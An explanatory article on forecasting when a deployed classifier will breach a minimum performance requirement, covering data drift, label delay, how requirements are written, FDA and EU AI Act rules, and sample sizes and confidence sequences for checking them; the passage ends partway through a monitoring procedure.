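# Predicting when a deployed classifier will fall below its minimum performance

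## Classifiers, performance measures and how operating conditions change

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sends an email to the inbox or the junk folder, and a hospital's early-warning system marks a patient as likely or unlikely to need intensive care within a day. Developers usually build a classifier by machine learning. They gather past cases whose correct class (the label) is known, and an algorithm fits a rule that predicts the label from inputs such as the words in the email or the patient's blood tests. They then test the rule on labelled cases they did not use for fitting, and deploy it if it does well enough.

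Performing "well enough" often means meeting a written minimum. The test before launch covers only the conditions at that time, but after launch the classifier generally stays the same while patients, spammers, cameras and record-keeping change. Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, describe a model that learned to recognise mobile phones before smartphones came out. Even if it made no mistakes then, it would perform very poorly on modern pictures. Because phones changed gradually, its accuracy would have declined over time and eventually fallen below whatever minimum its owner had set. An owner would like to know in advance when that will happen.

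### Measuring a classifier

Suppose a clinic uses a screening classifier to pick out patients for a follow-up examination. The prevalence, which is the share of patients who have the condition, is one in five. The results at launch for every 1,000 patients are as follows.

| | Classifier flags the patient | Classifier passes the patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 180 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 200 |
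| Does not have it | 40 (false positives) | 760 (true negatives) | 800 |

Such a table is a confusion matrix, and the common measures are ratios calculated from its cells. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, here 940 out of 1,000, or 0.94. Sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of positive cases that it flags, here 180 out of 200, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it does not flag, here 760 out of 800, or 0.95. Precision, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of flagged cases that are positive. True positives make up 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 of all patients and false positives make up 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04, so precision is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 0.82.

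The clinic requires precision of at least 0.70, so that no more than three in ten follow-up examinations go to people without the condition. Precision is comfortably above this minimum at launch. But it is calculated from both rows of the table, so it depends on how many patients fall in each row, whereas sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from a single row. If prevalence falls to about 11.5%, precision drops to 0.70 even though the classifier hasn't changed, while accuracy rises slightly.

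Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that accuracy and precision change with the class mix even when the classifier's decision rule stays the same. Ackerman and colleagues exclude changes in the class mix from their definition of drift because, they argue, these would not normally affect accuracy. That is roughly true of the screening classifier's accuracy, but not of its precision, which is what the clinic has promised.

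Most classifiers first score each case, then flag those with scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more true positives but also more false positives. To evaluate the scores independently of any threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random ranking gives 0.5. The AUC does not show whether the clinic is meeting its requirement, because the requirement concerns the patients above one particular threshold.

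Scores meant as probabilities should also be calibrated. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) explains that in a well-calibrated model, a prediction of 0.8 corresponds to an event rate of 80%. Similarly, a calibrated classifier is right 80% of the time when it is 0.8 confident in its answers. A model can rank patients well without being calibrated. Halving every score, for example, keeps the patients in the same order and leaves the AUC unchanged, but makes the probabilities wrong. The paper gives the example of a sepsis model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, which may underpredict the risk in a hospital where 20% do. Calibration matters for forecasting and monitoring because several methods that work without labels rely on the scores being calibrated probabilities.

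### Three kinds of change

Researchers sort changes in data by what moves and what stays put. Write X for the inputs and Y for the correct label.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the inputs, stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and now used on younger ones, while doctors diagnose by the same logic as before. Performance may fall or rise, depending on how well the model handles younger patients.

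Label shift is a change in prevalence, P(Y), while the distribution of features within each class, P(X | Y), stays the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia detector built in August from chest X-rays, 0.1% of which show the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. More people have pneumonia, but a lung with pneumonia looks as it did in August. The detector's error rates within each class stay fixed because its output depends on the disease only through the X-ray. If sick patients' X-rays have not changed, neither has the share of sick patients it flags. The clinic can therefore hold sensitivity at 0.90 and specificity at 0.95 while prevalence changes, but not if the disease also starts to look different.

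In concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, gives an example in which certain patchy shadows on a chest X-ray that doctors used to label bacterial pneumonia might, after 2020, be labeled COVID-19 pneumonia instead. If the X-rays themselves stay the same, this change can't be detected from the inputs alone.

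These types of shift can overlap. During an epidemic, the probability of pneumonia given a cough goes up, so P(Y | X) changes under label shift too. It still counts as label shift because the disease presents in the same way. Lipton and colleagues base the choice of assumption on the direction of cause and effect. Label shift suits problems where the label causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms, and covariate shift suits problems where the inputs cause the label. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* that a change in clinical practice or diagnostic codes can alter both a model's inputs and the definition of the outcome at once.

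### Do fixed models get worse with age?

Deployed models often degrade over time, at very uneven rates. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) ran an early systematic test in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They combined each of 32 datasets from weather, hospital operations, airlines and finance with four types of model, for a total of 128 pairs. In 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on the year of data before a random date and tested it on data from a random number of days later. They chose datasets without abrupt jumps and still found degradation in 91% of the pairs. Those models predicted quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature or the delay of a flight, so the result applies to classifiers only by analogy. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a guide to AI tools in pathology, also rightly points out that 91% is not the share of deployed tools that will degrade.

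The best evidence on a classifier in real use concerns the US Veterans Health Administration's Care Assessment Needs score, which ranks patients by their risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) kept the algorithm's original coefficients, recalculated its scores for every December from 2016 to 2020, and compared them with outcomes by the following March. This gave 27.8 million observations on 7.2 million veterans. The table covers patients whom the score placed in the top tenth for risk, and some of its figures come from dividing the paper's yearly counts.

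| Scores from December | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 48% | 18.3% | 89.9% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 48% | 18.7% | 89.9% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 47% | 18.4% | 89.8% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 50% | 15.7% | 90.0% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 48% | 14.3% | 89.9% |

Precision fell by 4 percentage points, which Kolla and colleagues translate into about 18,000 additional false positives. Monitoring accuracy would not have revealed the drop. The pattern resembles the screening classifier's. Combining the 2016 sensitivity and specificity with the 2020 prevalence gives a precision of about 14.9%, so the drop in prevalence accounts for most of the loss. The score flags the top tenth of veterans whatever their absolute risk, so when fewer veterans went to hospital or died, more of that tenth were almost bound to be false positives.

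Kolla and colleagues link the change to the pandemic, which seems only partly right. They found no significant drift from 2016 to 2018, but the largest single fall came with the December 2019 scores, whose 90-day window closed in March 2020, when the pandemic in the United States was only weeks old.

Two studies from July 2026 show that changes in performance vary between models and over time. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models or their thresholds. All four had passed their tests before launch. The AUC of the system that predicts deterioration on the wards fell from 0.82 to 0.81 in its first six months and to 0.78 after that. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out as widely as the real ones and lower when the predictions are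 too extreme, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then to 0.71, so its calibration declined well before its ranking did. Ranking declined more in the system that read scans, whose AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.79.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, covered a much longer period. They trained 21 image classifiers to tell male from female portraits in American school yearbooks from 1905 to 2013, retraining each one for every year on all earlier portraits. Averaged over those cut-off years, the classifiers lost between 7 and 14 points of accuracy on later portraits. Most models that sorted scientific abstracts by subject lost only about 3 points of AUC. Whether the image classifiers got worse depended on the cut-off year. All of those trained on portraits up to 1944 did worse on later years, but 18 of the 21 trained up to 1978 did better on later years than on 1978 itself. The 1978 portraits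 seem to have been hard to classify. The classifier that did best on later portraits got 86% of them right, while its 1944 counterpart got 97% of the 1944 portraits right.

Age alone is a poor guide to when a classifier will fail. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), the AUC of a model that predicts engagement with questions on an online forum fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, worse than chance, within 52 weeks. But in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a model of deaths in Hong Kong's intensive care units, trained only on patients from 2008, still reached an AUC of 0.85 on patients from 2018. A forecast therefore has to account for what is changing in the classifier's surroundings and how fast.

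### Label delay

All these studies were retrospective, so the correct answers were already available. An operator running a deployed classifier usually has to wait for them. Label delay, the time between a prediction and the arrival of the correct answer, varies widely. In Kopanitsa's hospital systems it was one to three days for a transfer to intensive care and two to eight weeks for a specialist's diagnosis. A bank may wait weeks for confirmation that a payment was fraudulent, as Prati and de Faria note, and if it turns down a loan applicant it never learns whether that person would have repaid. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) treats labels that never arrive as having an infinite delay.

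While operators wait for labels, performance can fall without anyone knowing. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this wait a "blind period". In a simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 as the environment changed over 20 steps. Monitors on its 22 input features raised sporadic alerts from the start, when there was nothing to detect, and the alerts bore no relation to the size of the change. A detector that compared precision on labelled cases with its starting value did better, but it fired several steps behind the drift when labels were a week late and never fired when they were a month late. The failure with month-late labels was almost inevitable because a month equalled 18 of the 20 steps, and operators with slow labels face the same problem.

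### Detecting, estimating and forecasting a violation

A violation is a period in which the classifier's true performance is below the requirement, whether or not anyone has noticed. Suppose the clinic's labels take two months to arrive, prevalence has been falling since January, and precision drops below 0.70 on 1 June. If the clinic learns of this in August from the labels for June, it has detected the violation. If it works out on 1 June, from the share of patients flagged that week, that precision must now be about 0.70, it has estimated present performance. If it announces on 1 March that precision will fall below 0.70 around the start of June, it has made a forecast with a lead time of three months. A warning is a false alarm if there is no violation at the time and none follows.

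The literature often uses terms like "monitoring" and "drift detection" without distinguishing between detecting a change, estimating the loss of accuracy and predicting a future violation. The method of Ackerman and colleagues compares the classifier's recent confidence scores with those from a baseline period and warns if the two sets differ significantly. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on handwritten digits without any 3s and then mixed 3s into the data. The test missed the change when the share of 3s was small but detected it when the share was larger. The method detects changes in the scores, but it does not estimate how much accuracy the classifier has lost or predict when a violation will occur.

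To name a date in March, the clinic first has to define its requirement well enough to tell when it is broken, including the period over which precision must stay above 0.70 and how sure the clinic wants to be. It then has to check present performance, because any error there will carry into the forecast. It also needs an environment model, which describes the conditions the classifier works in and how they change. Here the model would describe how prevalence moves from month to month and how that affects precision. Running the model forward gives the forecast. Somebody must also have decided on a response, such as a new threshold, retraining or withdrawal, or the lead time will be wasted.

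Finally, the clinic has to keep checking that the environment model still holds. In the veterans' data, for example, prevalence stayed between 3.8% and 3.9% from 2016 to 2018. An environment model that carried those three years forward would have predicted steady precision for 2019, the year of the largest fall.

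## How minimum performance requirements are written

A requirement has to specify six things before anyone can check it or predict when the classifier will violate it: the measure, the threshold, which cases count, the period to average over, how sure the user has to be, and what the user will do if the classifier falls short. If the clinic's contract had said only "the classifier shall be 90% accurate", it would have specified just the measure and the threshold, and nobody could have said whether the classifier was meeting it.

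### The parts of a requirement

Accuracy is the wrong measure for the clinic. The screening classifier correctly identifies 90% of the patients who have the condition and 95% of those who don't, so its accuracy stays between 90% and 95% at any prevalence. At a prevalence of 2%, its accuracy would be 94.9%, but nearly three in four of the patients it flagged would not have the condition. A program that flagged nobody would have a higher accuracy, 98%.

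Precision avoids this problem, but a supplier could meet a minimum for precision by raising the decision threshold until the classifier flagged only a few obvious cases, nearly all of them correctly, and missed the rest. The clinic can prevent this by fixing the decision threshold or by also setting a minimum for sensitivity. In its guidance on updates to medical AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly asks manufacturers how they will make sure that improving performance in one area, such as sensitivity, does not reduce it unacceptably in another, such as specificity.

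A measure also depends on what counts as the right answer, which FDA calls the reference standard. Manufacturers have to justify their choice of standard and say how uncertain it is. The clinic's standard is the result of the follow-up examination. If better equipment let the clinic find cases the examination used to miss, precision would rise without any improvement in the classifier.

The threshold needs a reason, as the clinic's 0.70 has. The FDA likewise asks manufacturers which clinical considerations their figure is based on. If the clinic had picked 90% because it is a round number, it could not judge how bad 88% was.

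Whether a classifier meets its minimum can also depend on whose results count. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 patients are under 50 and the condition is rarer among them. The classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity in both age groups, and the totals are the same as at launch.

| | Patients | With the condition | True positives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 200 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.49 |
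| 50 and over | 800 | 190 | 171 | 30.5 | 0.85 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 180 | 40 | 0.82 |

The average precision is well above 0.70, but more than half of the younger patients called back don't have the condition. For their precision to reach 0.70, the false positive rate among them would have to drop from 5% to about 2%. The clinic may accept the lower precision, perhaps because the disease is more dangerous in younger people. It should then write down a separate minimum for them, so that the lower figure is a deliberate choice.

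Operating conditions need the same care, because a supplier can use them to exclude failures that would otherwise count as violations. If the contract applies the requirement only "at a prevalence between 15% and 25%", poor performance at a prevalence of 11% is not a violation, even though patients go through the same unnecessary examinations. Such limits are reasonable only if the clinic can tell when prevalence is outside them and then stops relying on the classifier.

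The time window matters because an average over a long period can hide a short failure. Suppose prevalence is 20% for nine months of the year and 8% for the other three, with the same number of patients each month. Precision is then 0.82 for nine months and 0.61 for three, but 0.79 over the whole year. With a very short window, chance alone can look like a failure. If the classifier flags ten patients a day and the clinic judges each day separately, fewer than seven of the ten will have the condition on about one day in eleven, even though true precision is 0.82. A rolling window is also stricter than fixed calendar quarters, since a period of low precision that spans two quarters may not bring either quarter below the minimum.

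Whether a classifier passes can depend on how the requirement treats uncertainty. Say a clinic requires a precision of 0.70, and 66 of the 100 patients the classifier flags in a month turn out to have the condition. That is below 0.70, but a classifier with a true precision of 0.70 would quite often do as badly. If the clinic declares a violation only when it is 95% sure of one, the classifier passes. If the clinic must instead be 95% sure that the requirement is met, the classifier fails, and would fail even with 74 out of 100. With a sample of this size, the outcome for any count between about 62 and 78 depends on which rule the contract specifies.

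Finally, the requirement should specify what happens after a violation. Under FDA's rule for updates, if a modified device misses its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer records it and does not release the modification. When the classifier is already in use, the clinic has to choose between raising the decision threshold, adding human review, retraining the classifier and withdrawing it. That choice determines how far ahead a forecast has to warn the clinic. If retraining takes six weeks, two weeks' warning is too little for retraining but enough to arrange for doctors to review the flagged patients.

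With all this in place, the original sentence might become:

> With the decision threshold fixed at its launch value, follow-up examination shall confirm the condition in at least 70% of the adults screened and flagged at the clinic in any three consecutive months, and in at least 45% of those under 50. The clinic shall treat this requirement as met only while the results show with 95% confidence that it is. Otherwise, within two weeks, a doctor shall start reviewing every flagged patient before referral and continue until the supplier has corrected the classifier.

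This requirement is much longer, but two people with the same data would agree on whether the classifier meets it. The minimum for younger patients will be the hardest part to check, because the classifier flags only 18 or 19 younger patients per 1,000 people screened.

### Floors and margins

The clinic's 0.70 is an absolute floor. The clinic can set it from what it can tolerate, before anyone tests a classifier, and a supplier can't lower it by delivering a weaker classifier. But a fall from 0.82 to 0.71 within a month would not be a violation, because any decline that stays above the floor is allowed, although most operators would want to know about it.

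A margin ties the minimum to the classifier's own test result. If the clinic allowed a loss of five percentage points from the launch figure, the minimum would be about 0.77. If prevalence then fell steadily, the classifier would breach the margin at a prevalence of about 15.5%, well before it breached the floor at 11.5%. Margins are useful when nobody knows what level of performance is good enough but everyone agrees that it shouldn't get much worse. However, any error in the test result carries over to the minimum, so a lucky result can set a minimum that the classifier never met. A poor classifier also gets a low minimum. Checking a margin without labels requires a special statistical test.

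Performance can also decline gradually if the margin is measured from the previous version. With a margin of two points, six updates in a row could each pass and together lower precision from 0.82 to about 0.70. FDA guards against this by asking manufacturers to compare every modified device with both the original device and the last modified version.

### Human performance as the reference

When a machine takes over a task that people do well, such as spotting cars, human performance can set the standard. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) proposed that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect an image classifier's either. To make this rule checkable by computer, they had to measure how much frost, blur or glare people can tolerate.

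Hu and colleagues started from a checklist of hazards in computer vision and chose eight image alterations that match entries on it, including frost, defocus blur, JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast. The settings of these alterations are not comparable, and the same brightening can improve a dark photograph but spoil a pale one. They therefore put all the alterations on a single scale of visible change, Δv. It is 0 if people can't see the change or if the change improves the image. Otherwise it is 1 − VIF, where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing score that equals 1 for an image as good as the original and falls towards 0 as quality drops.

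About 2,000 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk then looked at original and altered photographs for a fifth of a second each and said whether they showed a car. For each alteration, the researchers estimated the Δv at which people's accuracy dropped significantly below their accuracy on the originals. They did the same for consistency, which is how often people gave an altered photograph the same answer as its original. The table gives some of these limits for two collections of photographs, ImageNet and the much lower-resolution CIFAR-10.

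| Alteration | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, consistency | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

For frost on ImageNet photographs, the classifier must be at least as accurate on images with a Δv of up to 0.84 as it is on the originals. It must also keep its answers on images with a Δv of up to 0.91 as often as it does on images that have barely changed. This second requirement, consistency, needs no correct labels, which is useful when labels are slow to arrive. But it does need a clean copy of every image. Testers have one because their software adds the frost, whereas a camera on an icy road captures only the frosted image. The method can therefore show before deployment how frost would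 affect a classifier, but it can't detect a violation in operation or predict when one will occur.

In this scheme, human performance determines only the range of conditions the requirement covers. The threshold is the classifier's own accuracy on unaltered images, so the rule in effect allows no drop in accuracy within the range that people tolerate. A classifier that was bad at recognising cars in perfect light could therefore pass.

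To meet the requirements with 95% confidence in Hu and colleagues' tests, a model's estimated shortfall plus 1.645 times its standard deviation had to be zero or less. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, had a shortfall of 0.0045 under random noise and a standard deviation of 0.0061, so it failed with a total of 0.0145. None of the 13 models passed, but their shortfalls differed greatly. One CIFAR-10 model dropped from 99.4% accuracy to 91.3% when the contrast changed, while the ImageNet models lost about half a percentage point at most.

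Those figures don't show that noise makes ResNet50 worse, because the shortfall is smaller than its standard deviation. Passing was also nearly impossible. ResNet50 classified 99.5% of the original images correctly, so even a perfect score on the noisy ones would have put it only half a point ahead, less than the margin of error of about one point. The sample size and the burden of proof therefore probably contributed as much as the models themselves to the failure of every ImageNet model. That explanation doesn't apply to the eight-point drop.

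The check found faults that an ordinary benchmark had missed. Under JPEG compression, one CIFAR-10 model ranked second of seven on the standard benchmark. In the new test, it also ranked second for accuracy but last for consistency. The benchmark applies each alteration at five preset strengths, and Hu and colleagues found that its images are biased towards mild changes.

They concede that human performance may seem too hard a target, and that they treated all settings of an alteration as equally likely, although heavy snow matters less for a car in the tropics. Another problem is that the accuracy requirement averages over the whole tolerated range, so good results on light frost can make up for bad ones on heavy frost, just as results for older patients made up for those for younger patients at the clinic.

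Cost is another obstacle, because the limits for frost differ so much between the two collections that each new kind of image needs its own experiment with people. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) proposes reducing this cost by reusing human results among alterations that look alike to people. For example, testers can apply results for Gaussian blur to glass blur, but not to motion blur. The paper also replaces pass or fail with two indices, which measure how closely a model matches human performance and how far it surpasses that performance.

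A human reference of this kind would not help the clinic much, because a fall in prevalence doesn't change any individual patient's results. The classifier could pass every such test and its precision could still drop below 0.70.

### Requirements on the whole system

Patients in a screening programme go through the classifier and then a follow-up examination, and whoever pays for the programme cares about the combined result. Suppose the programme must find at least 80% of the people who have the condition, and the examination detects 95% of the cases that reach it. The classifier's sensitivity, *s*, must then satisfy *s* × 0.95 ≥ 0.80, so it must be at least about 0.84. At launch the classifier's sensitivity is 0.90, so the programme finds 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of cases. If the examination's detection rate slipped to 88%, the programme would find only 79%, even though neither the classifier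 nor its patients had changed. The classifier would then need a sensitivity of 0.91 to meet the requirement. This calculation assumes that the 95% rate holds for the patients the classifier sends on. If they are unusually easy or hard to diagnose, the clinic needs data on the two steps combined.

Deriving a requirement from the needs of the whole system can also show that it uses the wrong measure. When falling prevalence has pushed precision down to 0.70, unnecessary examinations per 1,000 patients have risen only from 40 to 44, and total follow-up examinations have dropped from 220 to about 148. A clinic worried about its budget would have no reason to call this a violation. The floor of 0.70 makes sense if the clinic cares about precision itself, for instance because the clinic tells patients it calls back how likely they are to have the condition.

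Under UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the whole product is acceptably safe. They attach safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, to the claims in the argument. If a vehicle's cameras miss pedestrians more often than the threshold allows, the claim attached to that indicator no longer holds and the developer has to revisit the argument, even if nobody has been hurt. The developer chooses the indicators and thresholds, because UL 4600 doesn't prescribe values.

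### What regulators ask for

Regulators also leave the minimum performance figure to the developer. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (current version August 2025) describes a plan in which a manufacturer sets out in advance how it intends to modify an AI device and test each modification. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer doesn't have to submit a new marketing application for every change it covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

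The December 2024 version of FDA's guidance covers most parts of a requirement. FDA asks manufacturers to name the measures, acceptance criteria and statistical tests for every planned modification. The test data should represent the intended patients and conditions of use, and should generally come from different sites than the training data. Manufacturers should also say which high-risk subgroups they will evaluate. FDA asks how the acceptance criteria compare with those for the authorised device, but suggests no figures. The guidance isn't binding, although US law allows FDA to insist that a plan include performance requirements.

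These criteria apply when the manufacturer changes the device. The clinic's problem is that its patients change while the classifier stays the same. FDA touches on this when it gives data drift as an example of a trigger for retraining. It also asks whether the manufacturer has a plan for monitoring performance in real use and, if not, why none is necessary.

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for AI products to "high-risk" systems, which include biometric identification and many medical devices. In the European Commission's online text, Article 15 requires these systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare in the instructions for use the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 9 requires providers to test a system before launch against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic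 thresholds". Neither article gives a numerical value, though Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

The declared accuracy is the closest thing to a minimum, but Article 15 doesn't specify how far below it a system may fall before it stops performing "consistently". Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, has turned the article into a checklist. Some items are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy and error rates, and whether an alert system warns people when performance drops. Deciding whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use requires judgement, because the answer depends on context.

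Article 13 is more useful for forecasting. It requires the instructions to describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy and, when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people. For the screening classifier, this seems to call for a warning that precision depends on prevalence. If the supplier also stated the breaking point of 11.5%, the clinic could watch for it. None of these articles requires anyone to predict when the system will reach such a point.

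Article 72 obliges providers to collect and analyse performance data after launch, throughout a system's lifetime, to evaluate whether it still complies. They must base this work on a written monitoring plan. The Commission originally had the power to impose a standard template for the plan, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced this power with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

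The same regulation postponed the requirements themselves, including Articles 9, 13 and 15. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I, which is how most medical devices qualify. Lawmakers postponed them mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. Article 72 is not on the list of postponed provisions. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reads it as having applied to most of the Annex I group since 2 August 2026. It is unclear how much Article 72 can achieve for now, since providers would be monitoring compliance with requirements that don't yet apply.

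The Act applies to systems already on the market when the postponed requirements take effect only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic's classifier that launched in 2027 and never changed could therefore stay outside the Act indefinitely, however much the clinic's patients changed. Like FDA's plans, this clause covers changes to the product but not to its surroundings.

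FDA has publicly asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. The American Hospital Association's reply, *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*, points out that FDA's reporting tool has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths. The association suggests adding categories for the stability of the algorithm and for differences between the training data and the patients a device serves. It also wants the amount of monitoring to depend on risk, from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance.

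ECRI, a US patient safety non-profit, also replied to the request and is opening its own reporting channel to AI incidents. According to HIT Consultant, a health technology news site, ECRI's engineers and clinicians will investigate each incident that hospitals submit. If a design flaw poses a wider risk, ECRI will alert manufacturers, hospital leaders and regulators such as FDA. Such a channel can detect failures that somebody notices, but if the screening classifier's precision fell from 0.82 to 0.65, there might be no reports, because each additional false positive would look just like the earlier ones. Incident reports also don't include the total number of flagged patients, which is needed to calculate precision.

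## Checking a requirement with labelled samples

Under the clinic's contract, the requirement counts as met only while the results show with 95% confidence that the classifier meets its minimum performance. The number of labels needed to show this depends mostly on how far the classifier's true performance is above the minimum.

### How many labels one check needs

Suppose a classifier's accuracy must exceed 0.90, and its owner tests it on *n* labelled cases chosen at random. The owner accepts a 5% risk of passing a classifier whose true accuracy is 0.90, and wants an 80% chance (the test's power) of passing one whose true accuracy is 0.92.

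If the true accuracy is *p*, the measured accuracy varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Its exact distribution is binomial, but a normal curve is close enough, and NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, uses the same approximation. The owner's two conditions each fix the pass mark:

- At a true accuracy of 0.90 the standard deviation is 0.300/√*n*. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so the pass mark is 0.90 + 1.645 × 0.300/√*n*.
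- At 0.92 the standard deviation is 0.271/√*n*. To pass 80% of the time, the classifier needs a pass mark 0.842 standard deviations below its true accuracy, at 0.92 − 0.842 × 0.271/√*n*.

Setting the two equal gives

√*n* = (1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.271) / 0.02 ≈ 36.1,

so *n* is about 1,300. If the true accuracy is 0.95, the last term in the bracket becomes 0.842 × 0.218 and the divisor becomes 0.05. Then √*n* is about 13.5, and about 185 labels are enough. Halving the distance to the minimum roughly quadruples the number of labels.

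Only flagged patients count towards precision. The table applies the same formula to the clinic, assuming that it screens 1,000 patients a month and that precision changes only because prevalence does.

| Requirement | True precision | Flagged patients with labels | Months of screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.70, all patients | 0.82 | 80 | 0.4 |
| Above 0.70, all patients | 0.75 | 500 | 3 |
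| Above 0.70, all patients | 0.72 | 3,200 | 20 |
| Above 0.45, patients under 50 | 0.49 | 1,150 | 62 |

At launch the check is quick. At a precision of 0.75, the contract's three-month window provides just about enough patients. At 0.72 the classifier still meets its requirement, but three months of data would confirm this only about one time in four. The rest of the time, the clinic would have to bring in doctors to review every flagged patient. For patients under 50, the clinic is supposed to check the minimum every three months but would need more than five years of data to confirm it. It could accept lower confidence for this group or pool its results with other clinics'.

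### Why repeated checks mislead

The 5% risk applies to a single check. Suppose the clinic tests each month's patients separately and raises an alarm whenever it is 95% sure that precision is below 0.70. If true precision is exactly 0.70, each test has a 95% chance of raising no alarm. The chance of no alarms in 24 independent tests is 0.95²⁴, or 0.29, so the clinic has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in two years. This is the worst case, and at the launch precision of 0.82 false alarms would be very rare. Repeated testing favours the supplier when the clinic is looking for proof of compliance, because a classifier just below its minimum will eventually pass a monthly test by chance.

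Adding each month's patients to all the earlier ones makes the tests overlap, so the risk grows more slowly, but it keeps growing. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with 1,000 sequences of random outcomes. They set an ordinary lower confidence bound to be wrong 10% of the time. It was wrong at that rate when they checked it once, but when they recalculated it after each new outcome, the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

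A simple correction is to divide the 5% among the checks, which leaves about 0.2% for each of 24. The clinic would then need about 300 flagged patients with labels, instead of 136, to have an 80% chance of noticing in a given month that precision has dropped to 0.60. It would also have to decide in advance how many checks to make.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence avoids both problems. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, updated with each new label, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, however many labels are added. The clinic can therefore check the latest interval daily and act on it at any time.

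Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give several ways of constructing one. Their simplest formula, rescaled for outcomes that are either 0 or 1, puts the true average within

*x̄* ± 0.85 √( [ln ln(2*t*) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)] / *t* ).

Here *t* is the number of labels so far, *x̄* is the average outcome among them, and α is the risk that any of the intervals will ever miss the true value. Dividing by *t* narrows the interval as labels arrive, much as in an ordinary interval. The term ln ln(2*t*) widens the interval to allow for unlimited checking, and it grows slowly, from 2.0 at a thousand labels to 2.7 at a million.

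Suppose 780 of the clinic's first 1,000 flagged patients have the condition. With α at 0.05, the formula gives 0.78 ± 0.065, so the whole interval is above 0.70. An ordinary interval would be only ±0.026. Howard and colleagues recommend this formula only where simplicity is vital. They also describe versions that a computer has to solve numerically, and one of these is less than twice as wide as an ordinary interval over a very large range of sample sizes.

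### Testing for a harmful change

Podkopaev and Ramdas built a monitoring test from these tools. It detects violations of a margin and is designed not to raise an alarm when the data change without harming performance. The user chooses a loss for each case, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average loss is the risk, which in this example is the error rate.

1. On labelled data from before launch, calculate an upper confidence bound *U* on the original risk.
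2. Choose a tolerance ε, which is the increase in risk that the user can accept.
3. After each new label, or batch of labels, update a lower bound *L* on the risk in operation, using a confidence sequence.
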